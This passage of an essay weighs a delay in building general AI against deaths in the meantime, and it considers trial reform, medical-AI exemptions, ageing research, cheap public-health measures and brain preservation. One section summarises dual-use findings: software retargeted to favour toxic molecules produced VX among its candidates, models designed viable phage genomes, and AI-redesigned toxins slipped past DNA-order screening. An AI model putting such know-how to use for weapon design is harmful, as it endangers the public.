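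Not every disease allows such quick trials. Patients who died of Covid usually died within weeks, while a drug to prevent heart attacks may need years to show an effect. Trials can be shorter if researchers measure a stand-in, such as cholesterol, but stand-ins can mislead. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as intended, but a trial with 15,000 participants found more deaths among people taking it than among those who weren't. Quicker regulatory review is safer but saves less time. The US Food and Drug Administration began a scheme in 2025 to review some priority drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve, which takes less than a year off a 16-year path.

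Trial reform has a further advantage as a concession, because it would also speed up access to medicines that general AI discovers, which would probably need testing too. If governments used a two-year delay to cut two years from the route from discovery to patient, and would not otherwise have done so, general AI's cures would reach people on the same date as without the delay. The benefit would be smaller if general AI could have shortened that route by itself.

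After approval, companies still have to make enough of a drug and patients have to get it. Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, was on the American shortage list for much of the period from 2022 to early 2025. For older drugs the usual obstacle is access. The World Health Organization's *Global Report on Hypertension* (2023) found that only about a fifth of adults with high blood pressure had it under control, although effective pills cost very little. It estimated that raising the share to half would prevent 76 million deaths by 2050, which is nearly 3 million a year, or 4% to 5% of current deaths. Reaching that share would require no new drug and hardly any AI.

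In the base example of the timing model, an immediate 10% cut in mortality would raise the break-even delay from eight months to about three years. That cut would prevent about 6 million deaths a year, more than half the number caused by cancer. Trials of medical AI so far give no reason to expect an effect that large within a year or two. A programme that also paid for blood-pressure pills and similar neglected treatments would have a better chance of achieving it.

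### Do cures need general AI?

Amodei has made the best-known case that they do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which powerful AI achieves 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10. He means AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing problems, directing experiments and inventing new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. He argues that a few inventions, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that millions of AI scientists could produce such inventions at least ten times as often.

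Aguirre thinks tool AI can yield almost everything people want. To speed up medicine, he would give powerful tools to the biologists, chemists and doctors the world already has. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone will still share in the benefits if humanity waits until general AI is safe. Whether people now alive would share in them depends on the length of the wait. At present death rates, about 7% of them would die within ten years and roughly half within forty.

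Drug development helps show where the disagreement lies. Narrow AI has already cut Insilico's search for a compound to about a year and a half, so a general system that did this work instantly would save only that much more. To do much better, it would have to shorten trials or find drugs more likely to pass them.

Medical AI might shorten clinical trials as well as find better drugs, because drugs with larger effects are easier to test. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than existing ones. With a more effective drug, researchers would still have to wait for the disease to run its course, but they could finish recruiting patients much sooner.

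The largest possible gain is in phase II, where 71% of drugs fail. Avoiding those failures takes a better understanding of disease. Narrower methods can help with this, although it seems like a job for a general AI scientist. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic data linked their target to the disease. AlphaFold is also a narrow system, and it was the kind of rare invention that Amodei wants more of. But biologists had already chosen the problem of protein structure, worked on it for fifty years and collected the data.

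Using today's general models is a middle course between the two positions, and most proposals for a slowdown would allow it. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour working week is a gain of about a sixth, far short of a tenfold increase, though scientists are still learning how to use these systems and many reported their savings with older ones. Bostrom offers a stronger version of the idea, noting that a medical breakthrough could come from specialised applications of general AI that don't require its full deployment. For example, a company might confine such a system to drug research. That could achieve much of what Amodei hopes for, but it is safe only if the confinement works. The company would also have to build general AI first, which a strict ban would not permit.

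Neither side has shown that it is right about the long run. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes the Sanders–Casar bill on the grounds that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, and it probably could. But the difference between narrow and general AI matters less than it seems over a delay of a few years, because neither can get many new drugs through trials in that time without reform. If the delay lasted several decades, the difference could determine whether most people alive today live to see a cure for ageing.

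### Medical models that advance general AI

An exemption for medical AI could undermine the delay it is meant to make acceptable. A company that wanted to keep building general AI could call its next model a drug-discovery system, and that description might be accurate. Reading papers, forming hypotheses, writing code and interpreting results make up most of the work of both computational biologists and AI researchers. When they announced their bill, Sanders and Casar said that current models already "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, a model good enough to run a biology programme could probably help to build its successor.

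Limiting a system's training data is the best protection against this. A model that has seen only DNA or protein structures can't write software or make plans, whatever its owner wants. That is a good reason for Yudkowsky's strict conditions, but they exclude the systems that might help most in phase II, where researchers have to combine evidence from genetics, chemistry, patient records and the scientific literature. A size limit allows broader training but becomes less safe over time because, as Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms and data make a model trained with the same amount of computing more capable every year.

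A workable compromise would be to let medical systems learn from text, but have independent evaluators test each one for skill at AI research and for the ability to pursue long plans unaided. The licence would then depend on what the system can do rather than what its owner calls it. A government that subsidises this work by buying chips for protein design would also have to monitor how laboratories use them, because the same chips can train a language model.

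### Biological misuse

A narrow biology model can also be dangerous while remaining under control. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) made a small change to software that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it would favor them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of these molecules, and producing a nerve agent is much harder than drawing its structure.

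Viruses are a greater worry because they spread. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used versions of Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the same research brings us somewhat closer to designing viruses that infect people. A model like this could meet all of Yudkowsky's conditions, because they guard against AI that talks and plans, not against a person misusing the model.

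American policy once treated biology as a reason for stricter reporting rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower.

A small chance of disaster could cancel the medical benefit. Suppose an exemption for medical AI added a 1% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. That would raise the average person's yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, or about 13% of the present rate of 0.76%. Medical AI would then have to prevent more than one in eight ordinary deaths to make up for that added risk. Nobody knows the real chance of such a pandemic, and it could be far lower, but the medical gains expected over the next few years are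 also small.

Developers and governments can reduce the danger while keeping most of the benefit. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, but it published the model, so others can try to train it on them. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests against lists of dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that AI-redesigned toxins could get past this screening. After the companies updated their software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. An exemption could therefore require developers to keep the riskiest models on controlled servers, and a law could require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Cancer researchers would lose very little under either rule, but vaccine researchers, who need to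 work with human viruses, would have to apply for access.

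## Paying for research on ageing and longer life

Most medicines, including those that AI helps to design, treat one disease at a time. Many biologists who study ageing think this approach can add only a few years to life, because a person who survives one disease of old age soon faces the others. They would rather slow or reverse ageing itself. Paying for their research would be a natural concession to people who fear dying of old age during a delay.

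### Why curing one disease adds few years

An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every seven or eight years. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, describe American death rates with a curve that rises by about 10% for each year of age, which puts the risk at 1.4% at 65 and 6% at 80. If a cure removes a fraction c of deaths at every age, everybody then has the death rate of someone

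ln[1/(1 − c)] / 0.0966

years younger, where 0.0966 is the steepness of the curve. Life expectancy rises by roughly the same number of years. Cancer accounts for about a fifth of deaths in rich countries, so curing all of it would add ln(1.25)/0.0966, or 2.3 years.

Published estimates are similar. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* gives a gain of 2.2 years from eliminating cancer, and *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* gives 2.87 years from eliminating cardiovascular disease. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* gives higher estimates for cancer in Japan, 3.8 years for men and 2.8 for women at 1995 death rates.

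Ending all the diseases that become steadily more common with age would add far more. Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) estimate the gain at 17.4 years worldwide, compared with 3.3 years for the diseases that mainly strike infants, in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*. They also found that the benefits grow as more ageing-related disease is removed. By 2050, removing all of it would improve the world's health 5.9 times as much as removing a quarter. But they grouped the diseases by statistical patterns, and warn that these diseases may not share a biological cause that a drug could target.

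People waiting out a delay, though, need to survive only until the launch, so life expectancy is the wrong measure for them. A different disease fifteen years later may not matter if general AI can treat it by then. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging* says that people saved from heart disease are likely to die of something else "within a couple of years". That seems too pessimistic, since on the American survival curve an average 75-year-old has about an 80% chance of living another five years.

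Cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide. In the timing model's base example, an immediate cure for cancer would raise the break-even delay from eight months to a little over four years, even though it would add only two or three years to life expectancy.

### Slowing ageing and reversing it

Slowing ageing could eventually add many years to life, but it does little at first. *Tragedy and delight* points out that when researchers slow ageing in animals, the animals still die of much the same diseases, only later. Suppose a 70-year-old takes a drug that slows ageing by a fifth. After five years she has the body of a 74-year-old instead of a 75-year-old, and her death rate is only 9% lower than it would have been.

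The table below applies Scott and colleagues' curve to a delay, on the generous assumption that every adult starts treatment on the first day. The last row shows how far mortality would have to fall for present people to break even in the base example.

| Effect of the treatment | Cut in the risk of dying over 5 years | Over 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ageing 20% slower | 5% | 10% |
| Ageing at half speed | 12% | 24% |
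| Ageing stopped | 22% | 41% |
| Body set back 5 years, then normal ageing | 38% | 38% |
| *Needed to break even* | *19%* | *37%* |

Even stopping ageing completely in everyone would barely make up for either delay. But a single treatment that made everyone's body a little over two years younger would be enough to make up for the five-year delay, because it would lower death rates immediately. A funder who wants to offset a short delay should therefore favour treatments that repair existing damage over those that slow new damage, even if slowing damage would do more for a newborn.

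### Results in people so far

The most ambitious way to repair damage is partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one. Switching on some of these genes for a short time may make an old cell behave like a young one without changing what kind of cell it is. If the cell goes back too far, it may become cancerous.

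Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, is running the first human trial. Ledford (2026) explains in *World-first* that a virus carries three of the four genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye, where they work only while the patient takes an antibiotic. The company plans to treat up to 12 people, starting with patients who have glaucoma, a disease that blinds people by damaging the optic nerve. Park (2026) reported in October, in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, that the treatment appears safe in the first three patients and that two show early signs of better vision. Glaucoma doesn't kill people, so even complete success would not lower death rates. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it is not trying to rejuvenate the whole body at this point.

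Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems, has the best record for extending life in animals. The age by which 90% of mice had died rose by 9% to 14% even when they started the drug at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to 60 in people. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, takes such results as evidence that lifespan has no fixed limit.

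Results in humans are much weaker. In 2014 a related drug, everolimus, improved the response to a flu vaccine by about 20% in a trial with 218 older volunteers. In 2019 another drug of this type, RTB101, failed to reduce respiratory illness in a trial with about 1,000 people over 65. In the PEARL trial, which reported in 2025, 114 people completed 48 weeks on rapamycin or a placebo. Rapamycin did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain.

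Metformin, a cheap diabetes pill, became a candidate for slowing ageing because diabetics who take it seem to get fewer other diseases. That evidence is mostly observational, and doctors tend to give metformin to patients with milder diabetes, which may explain some of the difference. In a randomised trial of 1,874 people with advanced prostate cancer but not diabetes, metformin did not lengthen life, according to Peter Attia MD's *Metformin and cancer*. It might still prevent diseases that it can't treat. Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026) summarises a review which concludes that researchers have not yet identified who would benefit or how to measure the benefit.

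The TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) would settle much of this. Its designers want to give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia together. They discussed the plan with American regulators in 2015, but the trial has not begun. AFAR is still seeking donors on the project's official page, *The TAME Trial*.

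Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release substances that inflame nearby tissue. Clearing these cells makes old mice healthier. In people, a senolytic from Unity Biotechnology did no better than a placebo against knee pain in a 2020 trial with 183 patients. In another trial, 60 postmenopausal women received either occasional doses of two senolytics, dasatinib and quercetin, or no treatment. After 20 weeks, the drugs had not reduced bone breakdown, the trial's main measure.

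Only the prostate cancer trial was large and long enough to show an effect on deaths, and it found none. The field therefore has strong results in mice but no treatment known to slow ageing in people.

### The dispute over radical life extension

Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, thinks medicine can't raise life expectancy much further without slowing ageing. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and three colleagues studied whether life expectancy was still rising by about three years a decade, which they call radical life extension, in the eight countries where people live longest, Hong Kong and the United States. They found that progress had slowed markedly since 1990. At current death rates, about 5% of women and 2% of men in these places would live to 100, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life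 Expectancy Gains?*, which also collects replies to the study.

Further gains in life expectancy would require ever larger cuts in death rates. Olshansky and his colleagues calculate that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% fall in death rates at all ages, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% fall. The figure for men is almost exactly what the American curve implies, but the figure for women is about twice as high as the curve implies.

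Critics mostly accept the study's data but object to its title. Aubrey de Grey, a longtime advocate of life extension, replied that the study shows only that large gains need breakthroughs against ageing, and gives no reason to think them implausible. The biologist Steven Austad, who has bet Olshansky that somebody alive in 2000 will reach 150, said the study did not change his mind. Two demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research also argued for taking optimistic scenarios seriously, according to the institute's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024).

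Olshansky doesn't rule out such a breakthrough. In the book chapter *From Life Span to Health Span*, he calls the limit a "glass ceiling" that technology could break, though he adds that no treatment has yet done so. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a breakthrough is, which can't be determined from demographic records. De Grey is right about the title, but given the trial results above, the optimists still bear the burden of proof.

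By Olshansky's figures, a 20% fall in death rates may add only one year to women's life expectancy. In the base example, the same fall would still be enough for present people to break even on a five-year delay.

Such a fall would be hard to achieve quickly. Old-age mortality in the countries Olshansky studied fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019, according to Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, or about 1.2% a year. To offset a delay of five or ten years, a steady decline in death rates beginning at the start of the delay would have to be 9% or 10% a year, seven or eight times as fast.

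### How much money there is, and what a year is worth

Whether research on ageing receives a lot of money or very little depends on what is counted. The US National Institute on Aging has a budget of about $4.4 billion a year, but it spends most of this on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, and only a few hundred million on the basic biology of ageing. Private investors have put more than that into some companies. Altos Labs started work on cell reprogramming in 2022 with $3 billion. In 2025 its competitor NewLimit raised $130 million, and Retro Biosciences set out to raise $1 billion, having earlier received $180 million from Sam Altman.

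Philanthropists also fund the field. Hevolution, a Saudi foundation, originally said it could spend up to $1 billion a year, though by early 2025 it had committed only about $400 million in total. Finalists are now competing for the XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million prize for restoring muscle, brain and immune function in older people. A data centre at the University of Utah will assess whether the finalists' treatments work (University of Utah Health, *A New Chapter in Healthy Aging*, 2026).

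Nobody has offered to pay for TAME, which would cost between $45 million and $70 million according to MedPath's *A cheap drug may slow down aging*. Metformin's patent ran out long ago, so no company could recover the cost of the trial through sales. Public money would make the most difference in cases like this, because investors already have a reason to fund new drugs they can patent.

Scott and colleagues estimate how much people would pay for slower ageing. They start from the value that American agencies place on preventing a death, about $11.5 million for an adult of working age, and calculate what each person would pay for a longer and healthier life. They value slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy in the United States at $37.6 trillion, and enough to add ten years at $367 trillion. Almost four fifths of the one-year figure, $29.7 trillion, goes to people already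 alive, so the estimate remains very large on a person-affecting view.

By that estimate, the $70 million TAME trial would be worth its cost if it had a one in 400,000 chance of giving living Americans the extra year. The precise figure is not very reliable. An earlier calculation by Dana Goldman and colleagues valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51, while Scott and colleagues get $21 trillion for a comparable case. One of Scott's co-authors, David Sinclair, co-founded Life Biosciences. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the trial would need only a one in 400 chance.

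These sums measure how much people want longer lives, but they can't show whether research will deliver them in time. That depends on how quickly researchers can test a treatment and get it to patients.

### What extra funding could do in five or ten years

If the TAME trial of metformin began on the first day of a delay, it would take a year or two to recruit participants and six more to follow them. A five-year delay would end before the results came in, and a ten-year delay would leave people about two years to benefit. If the trial showed in year eight that metformin slows ageing by a fifth, and half the world's adults started taking it at once, this would prevent about 1.2 million deaths over the remaining two years, or about 1% of the total. A newly invented drug would normally take even longer.

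More money would let researchers run trials side by side instead of one after another. A billion dollars would pay for at least 14 trials the size of TAME, enough to test most of the old drugs that look promising. The money wouldn't shorten any single trial by much, because a drug that slows ageing takes years to show an effect. After two years, slowing ageing by a fifth lowers the death rate by only 4%.

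Treatments that reverse ageing would be much quicker to test, especially in the very old. On the American mortality curve, about 10% of 85-year-olds die each year, seven times the rate at 65. A trial of 5,000 people aged 85 could detect a 20% fall in deaths in about a year and a half. If a whole-body reprogramming treatment reached such a trial, a government could learn early in a delay whether to expect a large fall in mortality. But in the base example, even a 90% fall would have to arrive within about seven years to make waiting worthwhile. Reprogramming has so far been tried only in the eyes of three patients, so it is unlikely to meet that deadline, even with unlimited funding and help from AI.

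### Blood pressure, tobacco and vaccines

Cheaper measures could save more lives within a decade, and the evidence for them is far stronger. A trial in rural China covered about 34,000 people with hypertension in 326 villages. In some villages, the village doctors treated blood pressure by following a simple set of steps. Over three years, deaths from all causes were 15% lower there than in the villages with ordinary care, a reduction that no treatment for ageing has come close to matching.

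Blood-pressure drugs work this quickly because high pressure contributes to strokes, heart attacks and kidney failure at once. Researchers want a drug against ageing to work in a similar way. *An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality* makes the same point about risk factors in general, and argues that preventing early deaths can bring substantial gains.

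Controlling half the world's hypertension would require treating about 450 million more people and would prevent nearly 3 million deaths a year. If pills and clinic visits cost $20 to $40 a person a year, the programme would cost $9 billion to $18 billion annually, or roughly $3,000 to $6,000 for each death prevented.

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year. A 2019 task force led by Michael Bloomberg and Lawrence Summers estimated that a tax raising tobacco prices by half worldwide would save about 27 million lives over fifty years. That is only about half a million a year, but the tax would raise money rather than cost it. Smokers who quit also begin to lower their risk of a heart attack within about a year.

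Childhood vaccines already prevent millions of deaths a year, so the remaining gains come from reaching the roughly 14 million infants who get none, and from newer vaccines such as those against malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for around $5,000.

Together these measures might prevent 4 or 5 million deaths a year (7% to 8% of the total). If they took full effect at the start of a delay, the break-even delay in the base example would rise from eight months to about two and a half years. But health services would need several years to expand, so the measures would prevent fewer deaths in the first years of the delay.

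The timing model also changes which lives seem most worth saving. Health economists usually count a child's death as a larger loss than a 70-year-old's, because the child has more years ahead. If both can expect about 1,400 years after a successful launch, the two losses are nearly equal, and a government should save whichever lives cost least to save. If the launch fails to reverse ageing, the child's death is again the larger loss.

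Most of the benefit would go to poorer countries. In 2023 women's life expectancy was 83.7 years in high-income countries and 66.1 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. A retired engineer in Osaka who already takes blood-pressure pills would gain nothing from a vaccination campaign in Nigeria, and might think it poor compensation for a delay that could lead to his death.

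Better use of existing drugs could still help many older people in rich countries. The American SPRINT trial gave more intensive blood-pressure treatment to half of 9,361 people over 50 who were at high risk of heart disease but did not have diabetes. Over about three years, their death rate was 27% lower than with standard treatment. Those results apply only to people like the participants, and the benefit faded after the trial, when their blood pressure rose again. But the drugs are old and cheap, and doctors could prescribe them as soon as a delay began.

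Research on ageing is the better investment when the delay is long. De Grey has argued for two decades that early treatments need only keep people alive until better ones arrive, an idea he named in *Escape Velocity* (2004). At American death rates, a 60-year-old has an 86% chance of surviving a ten-year delay. Cutting his death rate by a fifth throughout would raise that to 89%, and so would halving the speed at which he ages. His chance of surviving a thirty-year delay is 21%. The same cut would raise it to 29%, while ageing at half speed would raise it to 55%.

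## Preserving the dying for possible revival

Better medicine helps only the people it keeps alive until the launch. Governments could offer preservation to those who die before then. A medical team would stabilise the brain or whole body of someone who had just died and put it into storage, and after a successful launch general AI might work out how to revive the person. Cryonics, the best-known version, relies on extreme cold. The physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed it in a 1964 book and thought it might become standard care for the dying, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*. Cryonics organisations have since preserved several hundred people, but nobody yet knows how to revive them.

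### How much delay a recovery share buys

Bostrom's timing model treats everyone who dies before the launch as lost for good. Suppose instead that a fraction f of them, the recovery share, go into preservation and return to life if the launch succeeds. If S = e^(−m₀t) is the share of present people still alive after t years, the share who can benefit from a launch rises from S to S + f(1 − S). Expected life becomes

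E(t) = (1 − S)/m₀ + [S + f(1 − S)] × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The chance of a successful launch applies to the preserved as well as the living, because an AI that had killed everyone else would hardly keep the freezers running. There is no longer a neat formula for the best delay, but it is easy to find by trying different values of t. These are the results for the base example, with its 20% starting risk:

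| Recovery share | Preferred delay | Risk at launch | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 0.7 years |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 17.0% | 3.0 years |
| 25% | 3.2 years | 14.3% | 6.9 years |
| 50% | 7.4 years | 9.2% | 19 years |
| 75% | 16 years | 3.7% | 92 years |

Present people would break even on a five-year delay with a recovery share of about 18%, and on a ten-year delay with about 34%. Cuts in mortality would have to be slightly larger, at 19% and 37%, because someone whom medicine saves early in a delay may still die before it ends, while someone who went into storage early should still be there at the launch.

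### Cooling and fixing a brain

Ordinary freezing ruins a brain because ice crystals push the cells apart and break the connections between them. Cryonics organisations try to avoid this by vitrification. They replace the blood with antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants, then cool the body until the fluid in it hardens into a glass without forming crystals. At −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, almost all chemical change stops.

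The drawback is that water leaves the brain faster than the cryoprotectant can enter it. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of a 2026 study by Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine, explains that a brain can lose half its weight or more. The cells then look so squashed under an electron microscope that nobody can follow a nerve fibre from one connection to the next. Researchers call a brain traceable if they can follow its fibres this way. This matters because most of them think the pattern of connections holds a person's long-term memories.

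Fahy's team partly reversed the shrinkage in rabbit brains by diluting the cryoprotectant. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, became easier to see, but the fibres still could not be traced clearly, and further dilution made some neurons burst. The team reports that it can prevent this but has not yet published the evidence. It also examined pieces of one human brain, from a 73-year-old cancer patient. The patient had been short of oxygen for two days before death, and the brain then went untreated for three hours. After partial rehydration the cells regained their usual shapes, but the team checked the rehydrated pieces only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections survived.

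Vitrified brain tissue can work again after rewarming, at least in small pieces. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, took slices about a third of a millimetre thick from the mouse hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, and stored them as glass for up to a week. After rewarming, the cells fired and passed signals to each other, and their oxygen use was about three quarters of normal. Repeated stimulation still strengthened the connections between cells, a change that neuroscientists believe underlies learning.

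German and colleagues then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull, but only one attempt in three gave slices they could test. They did not revive a mouse, and brain slices die within 10 to 15 hours. They warn that the results do not carry over directly to large organs, and that the results have little bearing on cryonics because the experiments left out the damage that happens around the time of death.

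Fixation preserves structure more reliably, but it kills the cells. Technicians pump in an aldehyde, such as formaldehyde, which links neighbouring molecules and locks the tissue in place. Neuroscientists have long prepared brains for the microscope this way, and fixed brains can keep their shape in fluid for decades, though some of their molecules slowly degrade. To revive a person from a fixed brain, general AI would have to undo the chemical links throughout it, or scan the brain and run a working copy, called a whole brain emulation, on a computer.

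Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines the two methods. Fixation comes first and stabilises the tissue, so the cryoprotectant can enter slowly without shrinking it. Cooling comes last. Aurelia Song developed the procedure in 2015 to compete for a Brain Preservation Foundation prize, which required preserving the synaptic connections across an entire pig brain in a form that could last for centuries.

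*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (Song, 2026) describes how the foundation checked Song's work. Its founder, the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces at his own laboratory. He and a second judge, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the three-dimensional images and awarded her the prize. This is strong evidence that the method keeps the wiring of a large brain intact, though it doesn't show that anyone could read a memory from a preserved brain.

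### Starting after death

Song's original procedure begins while the anaesthetised animal's heart is still beating, which isn't legal for people anywhere, so she spent nine years adapting it at Nectome, a company she co-founded. In the new version, a terminally ill person receives a blood thinner and then takes a lethal drug under an assisted-dying law. Once a doctor has declared death, the team connects pumps to the circulation, washes out the blood, and sends in fixative, then cryoprotectant. The last step is cooling to −32°C, which needs only an industrial freezer.

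The team has to work fast. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), pig brains were well preserved when the washout began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but had clearly broken down when it began after nearly 18. Song aims for 12 minutes, and has finished the surgery on a pig in four and a half.

She also demonstrated the method on a rat for Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was considering an investment. She waited five minutes to imitate surgery on a person, and the process then took nine hours. Song stored half of the brain at −32°C overnight and put the other half in an oven at 60°C. Critch picked slices from both halves at random, had a laboratory in Berkeley image them and consulted several neuroscientists. He judged both halves traceable and recommended an investment of $550,000.

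The human evidence is much weaker. The best whole human brain that Song has preserved came from a 46-year-old man with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and preservation began about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth did not think even the better regions were traceable. Nectome now plans to work with terminally ill volunteers in Oregon, where assisted dying is legal.

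Nectome is selling this service, so a successful replication by a laboratory with no stake in the company would be valuable. The company has drawn criticism before for selling too early. MIT ended a contract with it in 2018 after press reports about how it promoted its technology (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). By then Nectome had collected more than $200,000 in deposits.

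### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Preserving the brain's wiring perfectly would be no use if memories depended on something that preservation destroys. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including 33 who specialised in the physical basis of memory. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections.

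The survey then described a brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would be possible in theory to decode at least some long-term memories from it. The median for a working emulation that reproduced the animal's memories was 40%, or 62% if researchers had recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells beforehand.

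The scientists disagreed more sharply than these medians suggest. Their answers to the question about decoding clustered around 10% and 75%, with fewer in between. The memory specialists were also less hopeful than the others (30% against 50%), though there were so few of them that the difference may be due to chance. Only 7% to 12% of the scientists who received an invitation responded. Two of the survey's three authors work for organisations with an interest in preservation, though the invitation said only that the survey was about memory.

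In 2026 the same group asked 334 American doctors about revival itself. The doctors were told to imagine an elderly patient whose preservation had begun within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies confirming that the synapses were intact. The median doctor thought there was a 25% chance that somebody could eventually revive this patient (Zeleznikow-Johnston, 2026, *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*). On a separate question, 47% called revival implausible and 28% called it plausible.

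Most doctors would still help patients who wanted to try. About 71% would allow a blood thinner before death. In assisted-dying cases, 44% would let the procedure begin once the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, while 29% were opposed. If the law permitted this, teams would not have to rush to begin after the heart stopped, and they could use the version of the method that won the prize.

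### From a good method to a recovery share

The recovery share is the product of four numbers: the fraction of dying people who take part, the fraction of those who are preserved well, the fraction of those who survive storage, and the fraction of those who are eventually revived. If any one of these is low, the recovery share is low.

In a reply to readers of his paper, Bostrom wrote that the social obstacles to cryonics seem formidable. Hardly anyone has signed up, though he gives a "somewhat decent chance" that existing technology has been good enough for decades. He thinks people are also put off by the prospect of waking up without their friends and routines. A short delay before revival would lessen that disruption.

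Storage is the least worrying part over a delay of five or ten years, provided somebody keeps paying for it. In the 1970s nine bodies thawed in a vault at a Californian cemetery after the money ran out. The rat brain in the oven suggests that fixed brains tolerate warming better, and Nectome claims in *Less Dead* that its preserved bodies would last hundreds of years in the cold.

The table combines some possible values, with 95% of preserved people surviving storage in every row. In the first row, about one in twenty deaths in every country is assisted, as in Canada, and all of those people choose preservation.

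| Take part | Preserved well | Revived | Recovery share | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 25% | 1.1% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 7.1% | 2.4 years |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 58% | 26 years |

If the doctors' estimate of 25% is right, teams would have to preserve about 77% of everyone who dies, and do it well, for present people to break even on a five-year delay. Breaking even on a ten-year delay would be impossible, because the recovery share could never exceed 25%.

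However, the doctors' figure may be too low for this purpose. They were estimating the chance of revival in any future, while the recovery share applies only if general AI has arrived and works as intended. Advocates of preservation find it odd to expect such an AI to reverse ageing but be unable to do anything with a well-preserved brain. That is a good argument if the obstacle is the difficulty of the repair, but not if the memories are gone, since no amount of intelligence can recover information that the brain no longer contains. If such an AI raised the chance of revival to 60%, preserving about a third of the dying would be enough for a five-year delay.

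The date of revival also matters to people who discount the future. The median neuroscientist expected the first human emulation around 2125. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life then is worth about a twentieth of a year now, so the offer's value to them depends on general AI bringing that date forward.

### Prices, staff and very cheap preservation

The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges about $28,000 to preserve a whole body, which doesn't include a team at the bedside. Alcor, in Arizona, charges about $80,000 for a head and $220,000 for a whole body, and many of its members pay through life insurance. Preserving all 62 million people who die each year would cost $1.7 trillion at the Cryonics Institute's price, $5 trillion at Alcor's price for a head, and almost $14 trillion at Alcor's price for a whole body. The world spends about $10 trillion a year on health care.

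A programme on that scale would be much cheaper per person, since today's organisations handle only a few cases a month. If each case took four people nine hours, the length of the rat demonstration, the procedures would occupy about 1.2 million full-time workers, with roughly 64,000 under way at any moment. The world has around 30 million nurses, so the burden would be heavy but not absurd. Keeping a team within a few minutes' reach of people who die without warning would be harder.

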